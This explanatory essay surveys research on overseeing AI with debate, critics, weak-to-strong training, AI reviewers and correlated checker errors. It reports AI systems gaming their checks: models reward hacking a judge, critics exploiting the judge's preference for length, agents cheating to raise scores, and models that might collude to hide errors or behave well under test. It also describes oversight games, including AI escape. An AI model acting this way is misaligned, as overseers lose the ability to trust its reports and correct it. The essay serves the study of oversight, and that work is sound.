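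Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that few people know much about, such as "mirror life" and the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing they learned from one could affect their judgment of another.

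Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, each participant questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Since the adviser sometimes defended the false statement, people needed to hear the other side.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The debate group also started about ten points behind the comparison group, which left it more room to improve. When the researchers combined several people's judgments of the same debate in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but this takes more human time, which debate is meant to save.

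Carro and colleagues also tested whether people applied what they had learned to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that they did.

These debaters had to defend an assigned side, while Irving and colleagues' proposal lets both argue for the truth. Assigning sides makes the test harder, because one of two equally capable models is always trying to mislead the judge. It also makes the results a poor guide to how often debaters would lie if they could choose.

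Debates helped AI judges less reliably than they helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve results. In some panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

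### Training a model against a critic

Developers could also use debate during training, when people cannot read all of a model's answers. An AI judge can score them instead, but the model may then learn to fool the judge rather than do the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. They trained one Gemini model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that argued the solutions were wrong. A smaller model, which stayed fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers kept the answer key out of training and used it to measure how often the judge was fooled.

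When the model trained without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge about as accurate as before, and the model kept most of what it had learned. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

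The gain of two percentage points is small. The steadiness matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when the model has peaked and so don't know when to stop. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it wrote increasingly long criticisms and won almost every exchange because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also stopped it from explaining complicated errors properly. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and similar research by Wells and colleagues found critics winning with spurious objections. Once the limits were in place, training needed no human verdict on individual solutions, but people had been needed to notice that the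 game was unbalanced and fix its rules.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Critics and debates are meant to improve the judgement that a model learns from. Weak-to-strong training instead accepts flawed judgement and relies on the stronger model to learn the intended behaviour despite the errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the method to study how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, with a weaker model standing in for the people.

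The weaker model, or teacher, labels a set of examples and makes some mistakes. The stronger model, or student, trains on those labels, and researchers then test it against the correct answers. The student can end up more accurate than its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates this with a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up right 75% of the time.

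This is possible because the student already knows things that the teacher doesn't. Suppose a weak teacher labels changes to payment code as safe or unsafe, and its mistakes are scattered at random. The stronger student may already have a good idea of what makes code unsafe. Applying that idea fits most of the labels and is simpler than memorising each mistake, so training may lead the student to rely on it. But if the teacher always approves changes that write card numbers to a log, the student can learn to approve them too. This is the same problem as in the diamond example, where a system could learn either the truth or what its supervisors believe.

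*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examined how much stronger models imitate the mistakes of the weaker models that supervise them. Adding a simple term to the training objective improved results on most of its 22 language datasets. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies mathematically how this kind of training draws on the stronger model's prior knowledge, but only in two-layer networks, which are far simpler than language models.

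The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and training on correct answers would give 80%, a student at 70% has recovered half the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the best existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. On the scale in the example, the human researchers' student would score 64.6% and the agents' student 79.4%.

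The models in this experiment were very small, and Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models it uses in its products. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring method. In its technical report, Anthropic says the agents sometimes raised their scores by cheating in ways the researchers had not anticipated. It concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from carrying out ideas to designing good tests. The agents saved people a lot of research time, but only because people had built a test with known answers.

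### Overseeing a much stronger system

All these methods get harder as the capability gap between the checker and the system it checks grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder, using four games in which one AI tries to escape oversight and another tries to stop it. The models were rated on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven.

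The researchers had models of different strengths play against one another and worked out how skill at each game rose with general ability. From those trends they estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
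| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

The figures already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model helps make a slightly stronger one trustworthy, and that one then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models are easier to manage, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the overall chance of success is about 51%. Success rates fell further as the gap grew beyond 400 points.

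Engels and colleagues found that greater ability helped the two sides unequally. Encouragingly, judges in debate improved with general ability, while debaters became no better at persuading them. In the code game, ability helped the attacker more. But stronger attackers won mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

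These results don't estimate how often real oversight would fail. The models date from early 2025, the researchers told them to behave badly, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. In the wargame, another AI narrated the story and decided whether the escape succeeded. Still, the study is evidence against assuming that a somewhat weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one just because checking is often easier than doing.

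### AI reviewers in everyday use

In practice, companies mostly use AI to check work by systems of similar ability. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that the reviewer would have stopped about a third of them before they reached users.

Real incidents are a good test of an AI reviewer because the bugs clearly mattered. All of them had got past the existing checks, so the AI reviewer would have been useful even though it would have missed about two-thirds of them. But the comparison is unfair to human reviewers because it leaves out every bug they had caught, and the AI might have missed many of those. A company deciding whether to rely on the AI reviewer would also need to know how many false alarms it raises.

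People and AI seem to catch different problems when they review scientific papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial that added AI reviews to the human ones at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality.

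Authors were less convinced, with about 34% agreeing that the AI had raised important points missing from the human reviews and 38% disagreeing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* family journals. They made 260 comments about specific weaknesses of the AI reviewers and 132 about specific strengths. This ratio doesn't show that the reviews were mostly bad, because people may be quicker to write down complaints than praise.

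Surveys like these measure what people think of a review, and a persuasive review can be wrong. Cancer screening allows a stronger test, because later diagnoses show which scans the readers got wrong. Researchers can randomly assign women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, then count the cancers found at screening, the healthy women called back unnecessarily, and the cancers that appear before the next appointment. The last count matters because it includes tumours that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Code review has no equivalent follow-up, so a fault that every reviewer misses may stay hidden until it causes an incident.

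## When does an AI checker share the faults of the system it checks?

A company whose AI checker misses some errors can easily add a second checker and a third. Suppose the online shop's agent makes an error in 5% of its pull requests, and three AI checkers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, so only 0.04% of pull requests get through with an error.

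Now suppose half of the agent's errors are blind spots that all three checkers share. For example, none of them might test what happens when a customer pays with a second card. Even if each checker still misses only 20% of the other errors, about 2.5% of pull requests now get through with an error, 63 times as many as without the shared blind spots.

With blind spots that large, each checker misses 60% of all errors, and a company that tested one of them would probably notice. Smaller blind spots are harder to detect. In the last column of the table, each checker misses 20% of all errors, but half of those misses come from blind spots that every checker shares.

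| Number of checkers | Errors that get through per million pull requests, if checkers are independent | If half of all errors are shared blind spots | If a tenth of all errors are shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 26,000 | 5,556 |
| 3 | 400 | 25,200 | 5,062 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

The independent case and the last column have the same number for one checker, so the company can't tell which situation it is in by testing checkers one at a time. In the last column, a second checker removes almost half of the remaining errors, but a third removes hardly any. Each extra checker still adds false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, independently of the others, three checkers together reject 14% of good changes and ten reject 40%.

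### How alike are models' mistakes?

Two systems' mistakes are correlated if they fall on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Counting how often two models agree doesn't reveal this, because accurate models will often agree just by both being right. Two models with unrelated errors will both be right on 81% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on only 25% if each is right half the time.

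*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* corrects for accuracy with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose each model gets 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.3. Independent models score 0. CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence, so two models that give nearly equal probability to the same two options count as similar even if they choose different ones.

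*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On Helm, a set of test results for 71 models, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models from the company Hugging Face, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance, which was lower because most questions had ten options.

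Some of the overlap comes from models sharing a developer or an architecture. In the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture matched about 8 points more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

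### What happens as models improve

More accurate models made more similar mistakes in both studies. On Helm, the mistakes of two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched over 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and hard questions explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the study didn't establish its cause.

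Part of the trend may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, two good models can agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes than of a poor one's. A cleverly written wrong option can also mislead both models and people. The models are also old, and all the questions were multiple choice.

Even if better models do share a larger proportion of their errors, they can make fewer shared errors in total. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and a second model shares half of its errors, so both are wrong in the same way on 10% of questions. Later versions are wrong 5% of the time and share 80% of their errors, so both are wrong in the same way on only 4% of questions. The pair has become more reliable, but the second model now catches a fifth of the first one's errors instead of half, at the point when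 the remaining errors are hardest for people to find.

Test scores can show that models fail together, but they give little evidence of why. In a more direct experiment, reported in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues used activation oracles, AI models that answer questions about what is going on inside another model. They trained oracles from two versions of a language model, one with a planted fixation on Italian food and the other with a planted fixation on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. Another 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern.

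Each fixation was easy for one oracle and hard for the other, so the misses can't be due to one fixation being better hidden. The experiment is good evidence that a checker can inherit a blind spot from the model it comes from, but it doesn't show how often this happens with faults nobody planted.

### Judges that prefer answers like their own

Developers often use a language model to mark the answers of other models. Earlier studies found that such judges favour their own answers, so many developers choose a judge that isn't one of the models being marked. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested whether this is enough to prevent bias. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to hard questions in 14 subjects.

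All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

Models that resembled a judge tended to get higher marks from it, even when accuracy was held constant. The researchers controlled for accuracy because models that resemble a good judge are often good themselves and would earn higher marks anyway. The remaining correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, and were generally weaker for the larger judges.

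A judge's preference for an agent's work may come from shared assumptions rather than favouritism. Suppose the payment agent writes code on the false assumption that a bank never completes a payment after reporting an error. A judge that relies on the same assumption will approve the code whoever wrote it, so hiding the author's name won't help.

Kim and colleagues examined judges that mark an answer as right if it matches their own. Suppose a judge that would get 80 of 100 questions right marks a weaker model that got 60 right. The judge accepts 55 of the 60 right answers and rejects 25 of the 40 wrong ones. On the model's other 15 wrong answers, the judge is wrong too. If both chose at random among three wrong options, they would match on five of these, and the judge would award 60 marks, which happens to be the correct total. If they match 60% of the time, as on Helm, they match on nine,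 and the judge awards 64.

A judge underrates a stronger model, by contrast, because it rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. In the real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A company that uses a weak AI to check a strong one can therefore expect false alarms on questions that the strong AI gets right and the weak one gets wrong.

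### Does AI checking create false confidence?

Catalini and colleagues argue that shared faults make AI checking worse than it looks. In their model, once AI is allowed to check, the cost to verify a task becomes the smaller of two amounts:

min(*w* × *t* / *S*, *ξ* / *K*).

The first is the human cost from before. The second is the cost of an AI check, where *ξ* is a constant and *K* is computing power. With enough computing power, the firm can apparently afford to check almost everything. But if the checker shares the worker's faults, the rate at which the AI's behaviour drifts from what people want rises from *η* to

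*η* × *κ*, with *κ* much greater than 1.

The firm's records would show plenty of checked work while the work itself got worse.

A *κ* above 1 means that AI checking is worse than no AI check. The harm comes from what people do when they trust the checkers. Shared blind spots alone don't cause it, since even the three checkers that are blind to half of all errors catch nearly all the others.

Suppose the shop can tolerate ten missed errors a day. With an error rate of 5% and no checkers, it can accept 200 pull requests a day. Three checkers with the large blind spot raise that to about 400. But if the shop believes the checkers are independent, it will calculate that it can accept 25,000. If it accepts that many, about 630 errors a day will get through.

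No measurement supports a particular value of *κ*, and Catalini and colleagues present the formula as a sketch. Kim's group found that models gave the same wrong answer roughly two to three times as often as chance would predict, but they tested exam questions, not how much more work firms would delegate as a result. Elasky and colleagues' experiments give some evidence against assuming a very large penalty. The critic was a copy of the model whose work it criticised, yet in three of five pairings it raised the judge's score by 14 points or more. Looking for faults in an answer is a different task from writing one, so a model can notice mistakes in its own answer.

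### Can models judge safety research?

Unlike exam questions, many research decisions have no answer key, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models against the opinions of experienced people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten recruited researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

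When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that they had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher who had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident scored one at least two points above the other. For these pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

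The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The others did no better than a model might by guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. This was true even of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score from 40% to 60%. The test is therefore large enough to show that these models fall well short of 77%, but too small to rank them or to distinguish a score slightly below 50% from guessing. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be roughly two in five.

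Fable 5's result probably wasn't just luck. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions asked for judgements of overall quality and warned against focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, but Baig and colleagues found that models focused on that anyway. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or only about three pairs. A panel of judges with this tendency would often make the same mistakes.

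The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have made the test harder for AI. Opus 4.6 wrote them and then helped to discard the weaker ones, so the flaws that remained were more likely to be ones that it, and perhaps models like it, couldn't detect. A company that uses one model to both write and filter work would leave the same kind of flaws for the next checker.

Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison favoured people, who beat chance only after a discussion that the models didn't have. One of the researchers agreed that it would be more precise to compare the models with pairs of people after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with ten people's opinions, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes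 have been right.

### Choosing a different checker

The most obvious remedy for shared faults is to use a checker from another developer. The activation oracles suggest that this works well for a fault peculiar to one model, since each oracle caught the fixation it hadn't inherited. It should work less well for faults that models pick up from the same source, such as a mistake widely repeated online. Similar training can also produce similar motives, so models from two companies might both have learned to side with their graders, as OpenAI's o3 snapshots did.

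Kim's results suggest that using a checker from a different company has a modest benefit. It lowers the match rate by 2 to 7 points, which still leaves the rate far above chance. A better approach is to measure how much two models' errors overlap and choose the checker on that basis, even if that means using a weaker one.

Suppose the shop's first checker misses 20 of every 100 errors. If the shop adds a second checker of equal quality that misses 16 of the same 20, 16 errors still get through. If the shop instead adds a weaker model that misses 40 of every 100 errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's, that model catches 12 of the 20 and only 8 get through.

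Differences between models may also help in training. In weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. The researchers also looked at questions that the weak teacher got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. The teacher's students got 42% of these right, so they must have learned something from it that the strong model didn't already know. These are correlations across 12 pairs of small models, though, and the researchers note that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

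### Getting facts from outside the models

A test can expose a mistake that every model shares, because the result doesn't depend on the models' judgments. If all the checkers rely on the assumption that a bank never completes a payment after reporting an error, one trial with the bank's test system can disprove it.

Models also do much better at research when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (range 1.15 to 4.37).

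This result contrasts sharply with *TASTE*, where the slightly older Opus 5 scored near chance. The two tests measure different skills, because *TasteVal* supplies the problem, while *TASTE* requires judging which problem and plan are worth pursuing. But both results fit the idea that AI judgement is most dependable where it regularly gets feedback from the world.

Safety research can get some of the same benefit. Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure that public tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced these failures and held up on a test the agents hadn't worked on, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. If an agent had merely learned to beat the original tests, its methods would probably have failed these extra checks.

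If the model that writes the tests has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code, the tests will have them too. Suppose an agent writes code for a shop and never considers that a customer might have a second card. It will write tests in which every customer has one card, and its code will pass them all. The shop would do better to take test cases from its records of what customers have done.

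### Planting errors to find the blind spots

A company can also measure shared misses directly. It could plant 200 errors in otherwise good pull requests and run all three checkers on each one. If each checker misses 40, its miss rate is about 20%, give or take 5 or 6 percentage points. If their misses were independent, about 0.8% of the errors, or one or two, would get past all three. If 20 get past, the checkers tend to miss the same errors, and the company should use the measured rate of 10% instead of 0.8%.

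Kim and colleagues similarly recommend comparing each judge's marks with known answers separately for every model it marks. A judge that marks one company's models accurately may mark another's far too high.

If none of the 200 errors gets past all three checkers, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of similar errors would. But if an AI invents the planted errors, it may share the checkers' blind spots and leave out the errors they miss. AI systems might also deliberately cooperate to hide one another's errors, and could behave well whenever they recognised a test.

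Errors that customers discover make useful tests because customers find them independently of any checker. When the shop learns that it has charged someone twice, it can add that fault to its set of planted faults and see which checkers, if any, catch it. It will still have no examples of the faults that nobody has noticed yet.

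## Does a chain of AI checkers have to end with a person?

Planted faults can show what an AI checker misses, but someone has to plant them, read the results and decide whether the checker is good enough. One argument that AI can't free people from checking starts from this point. In the online shop, an agent writes the payment code and an AI checker approves it. If the owner asks why anyone should trust the checker, the answer may be that a second AI has checked it, but the owner can ask the same about the second AI. The chain goes on for ever, loops back when two AIs check each other, or stops at a person. If it stops at a person, human capacity is again a limit, because that person has only so many hours.

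Naito answers the claim that AI can verify AI with a short version of this regress argument. A checker that is only probably right needs checking too, and a person who approves work because an unchecked checker passed it has certified something nobody reviewed.

### Where a chain can stop

The argument depends on two claims. One is that somebody needs a good reason to trust the last checker, which seems right. The other is that the human effort needed to get that reason grows in proportion to the amount of work checked, which is often false.

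A chain of AI checkers can end in a machine-checked proof, where people have to trust only a small program and read one statement. It can also end in a measured outcome. For example, the bank's records show whether a customer paid twice, whatever any AI concluded. Or it can end in a track record, as with a thermometer. Nobody reviews each reading, because someone once compared the thermometer with a known standard.

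Testing a checker once takes much less time than reviewing everything it passes. Suppose engineers spend 300 hours planting 200 realistic faults and studying which ones the checker catches. That is less than half the 667 hours needed to review one day's 1,000 items at the company with ten reviewers. If the company repeats the test every month because the models change, it spends about 2% of the time it would need to review everything.

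Naito's paper also gives a reason why an AI checker is harder to calibrate than a thermometer. A thermometer always gives a temperature, but the output of a general-purpose model might be a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, and each needs a different standard. A checker that only looks for double charges is therefore much easier to calibrate than one that decides whether a change is good.

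A track record can also mislead when conditions change. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that physicians had already diagnosed.

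People still have to decide what a proof must establish, which outcome to measure, and whether an old record applies to new conditions. But the amount of this work depends on how many kinds of task there are and how often things change, so it doesn't triple when an agent writes three times as many pull requests. The regress argument supports putting people at the top of the chain, but it doesn't show that they are a bottleneck there. The argument is much stronger for work that has no proof, no safe way to measure the outcome, and no relevant record.

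### Leike's plan

Research on how to make very capable AI pursue what people want, known as alignment research, may be that kind of work. Jan Leike's 2022 essay *alignment mvp* nevertheless proposed giving much of it to AI. "MVP" stands for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

Leike thought people might be unable to solve alignment for all future systems, but might manage the easier task of building one system aligned well enough to help with alignment research. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts. That system would help to align a more capable one, which would help with the next. Laboratories were short of talented researchers, and this approach would let them use computing power to get more research done. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to have one, so people could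 pick the best of a million ideas generated by machines.

He himself stated the condition that people must be able to recognise a good alignment proposal, possibly with help from an AI they trust. He added that if people can't do this, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

John Wentworth doubts that people can successfully outsource alignment research they don't understand. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he recalls a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment to be like that client. They may not know what to ask for or what is even coherent, and may hire a charlatan because telling experts from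 charlatans takes some expertise. They also won't notice when the job has gone wrong, so they can't fix it by trial and error. He recommends that the client learn more about the subject, and he thinks even partial understanding helps.

A later review of Wentworth's essay replies that people often understand ideas they could never have invented. If they couldn't, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how often a wrong solution would convince them.

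### Judging the researcher instead of the research

Josh Clymer tries to avoid this problem in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. People would judge how an AI looks for the truth, which they could do without knowing the right answer. For example, they would check whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. To keep their own opinions from affecting their judgments, they would choose questions they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal.

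Developers could then test the AI by withholding everything published after, say, 2020 and checking whether it forecasts later events better than people do or rediscovers major results. This would give the AI the kind of track record that can end a chain of checkers.

Clymer admits that the method fails if the AI is badly misaligned from the start. A system that wants human approval would look like an honest researcher for as long as people could judge its honesty, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that this is a real danger. Clymer's method therefore reduces the work of checking, because people no longer have to judge whether each result is right, but they still have to find out whether the AI is honest.

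Honesty may not be enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, assume that the AI researchers aren't secretly working against anyone, and argue that the plan could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they give several reasons why reviewers might miss the errors:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the ones left are the ones people are least likely to catch.
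- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test.
- Somebody has to combine many results into one estimate of how safe the next system is, and the results may share an assumption.

A shared assumption can matter even if no single study is careless. Suppose five studies find that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 1 in 20.

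Science has often recovered from bad collective judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on their mistakes being harmless, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

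In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike argued that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They could follow its work because it would be in their own field. He also reported that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. He suggested that if AI turned out to have poor research taste, it could try many things and repeat the most interesting results many times. A commenter objected that copies of closely related models may repeat the same subtle mistake, and that research requires judgements of taste throughout, even about what to put in a chart.

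Evidence from later in 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic set AI systems to work on deception and similar failures, and they found methods that beat ideas from experienced human researchers, so the plan can work where people can measure the failure. But most models did no better than guessing at choosing between research proposals. Leike thinks decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of his team's time, but Amdahl's law suggests that part would be much larger once AI did the rest of the work.

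### Who has the right to decide

Even when people have excellent evidence that a machine is right, someone needs the authority to act on it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) considers software projects where the agents are more capable than the responsible engineers. A decision trades off costs, risks and obligations that the project's owners answer for. An agent may predict the consequences better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make that tradeoff. Gholinejad, who labels this an opinion, would leave the boundary of human authority where it is as AI improves and make that authority easier for people to use.

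The programmer Armin Ronacher reaches a similar view in *The Final Bottleneck*. He argues that a machine that isn't sentient can never carry responsibility, so people have to understand what it produces. Whoever answers for the work therefore remains the bottleneck, as Ronacher says he was before AI.

His own comparison with the textile industry suggests that answering for work doesn't require understanding it. A weaver once answered for a bad piece of cloth, but later the factory answered for it by replacing it. A company can similarly answer for code that none of its staff has read, as long as it can pay for the damage. The shop can refund a double charge without knowing which line of code caused it. This doesn't work for harm that money can't undo, and it gives customers little comfort if the company goes bankrupt.

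Worse, a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, though they had no real control over it. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, "moral crumple zone." An engineer who must approve forty pull requests a day is in that position.

The opposite view is that a check exists to protect people, and it harms them if it adds errors or delay. Suppose the shop's fraud system blocks 1,000 customers a month, some honest and some dishonest, and an AI that reviews the blocks gets 1% of them wrong. A human reviewer gets 5% wrong and takes two days. Sending every case to the human would mean 50 wrong decisions a month instead of 10, and a two-day wait for everybody. On this view, keeping a human in control doesn't seem a good enough reason for the 40 extra errors and the delay.

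Naito answers the related objection that a nominal check is acceptable if AI makes fewer errors than people. He argues that where errors do severe harm, we should look at the number of failures instead of the error rate. If the error rate halves while the volume of work grows tenfold, there are five times as many failures. This is a good reason to limit the volume, but it doesn't justify keeping a reviewer who is wrong more often than the machine.

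The two views conflict less if people set the rules and leave most cases to the machine. The shop's owner could decide that the AI may unblock customers by itself, that anyone it refuses can appeal to a person, and that this arrangement ends if complaints rise. The owner keeps the right to decide, because the owner can take the decision back. But doing so requires being able to notice that something is wrong and having enough staff to do the job if the AI has to stop.

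### OpenAI's answer in its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses the same division of authority. The October 2026 version has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value, human agency, includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. So OpenAI, like Gholinejad, doesn't give a model more authority because it is more capable.

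But in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also says that models should use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what somebody wants.

If that works, the payment agent might realise that the manager wouldn't want to charge anyone twice, and the manager would have one less thing to check. The agent would also make more choices that nobody asked it to make. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and people still have to check whether a model behaves that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader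 what to do in hard cases, where losing a person's judgement would matter most.

### Reviewing decisions instead of code

Narayanan and Kapoor describe having a person approve everything an AI does as an extreme form of oversight. They expect that person to start approving things without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor. People can put their judgement to better use elsewhere.

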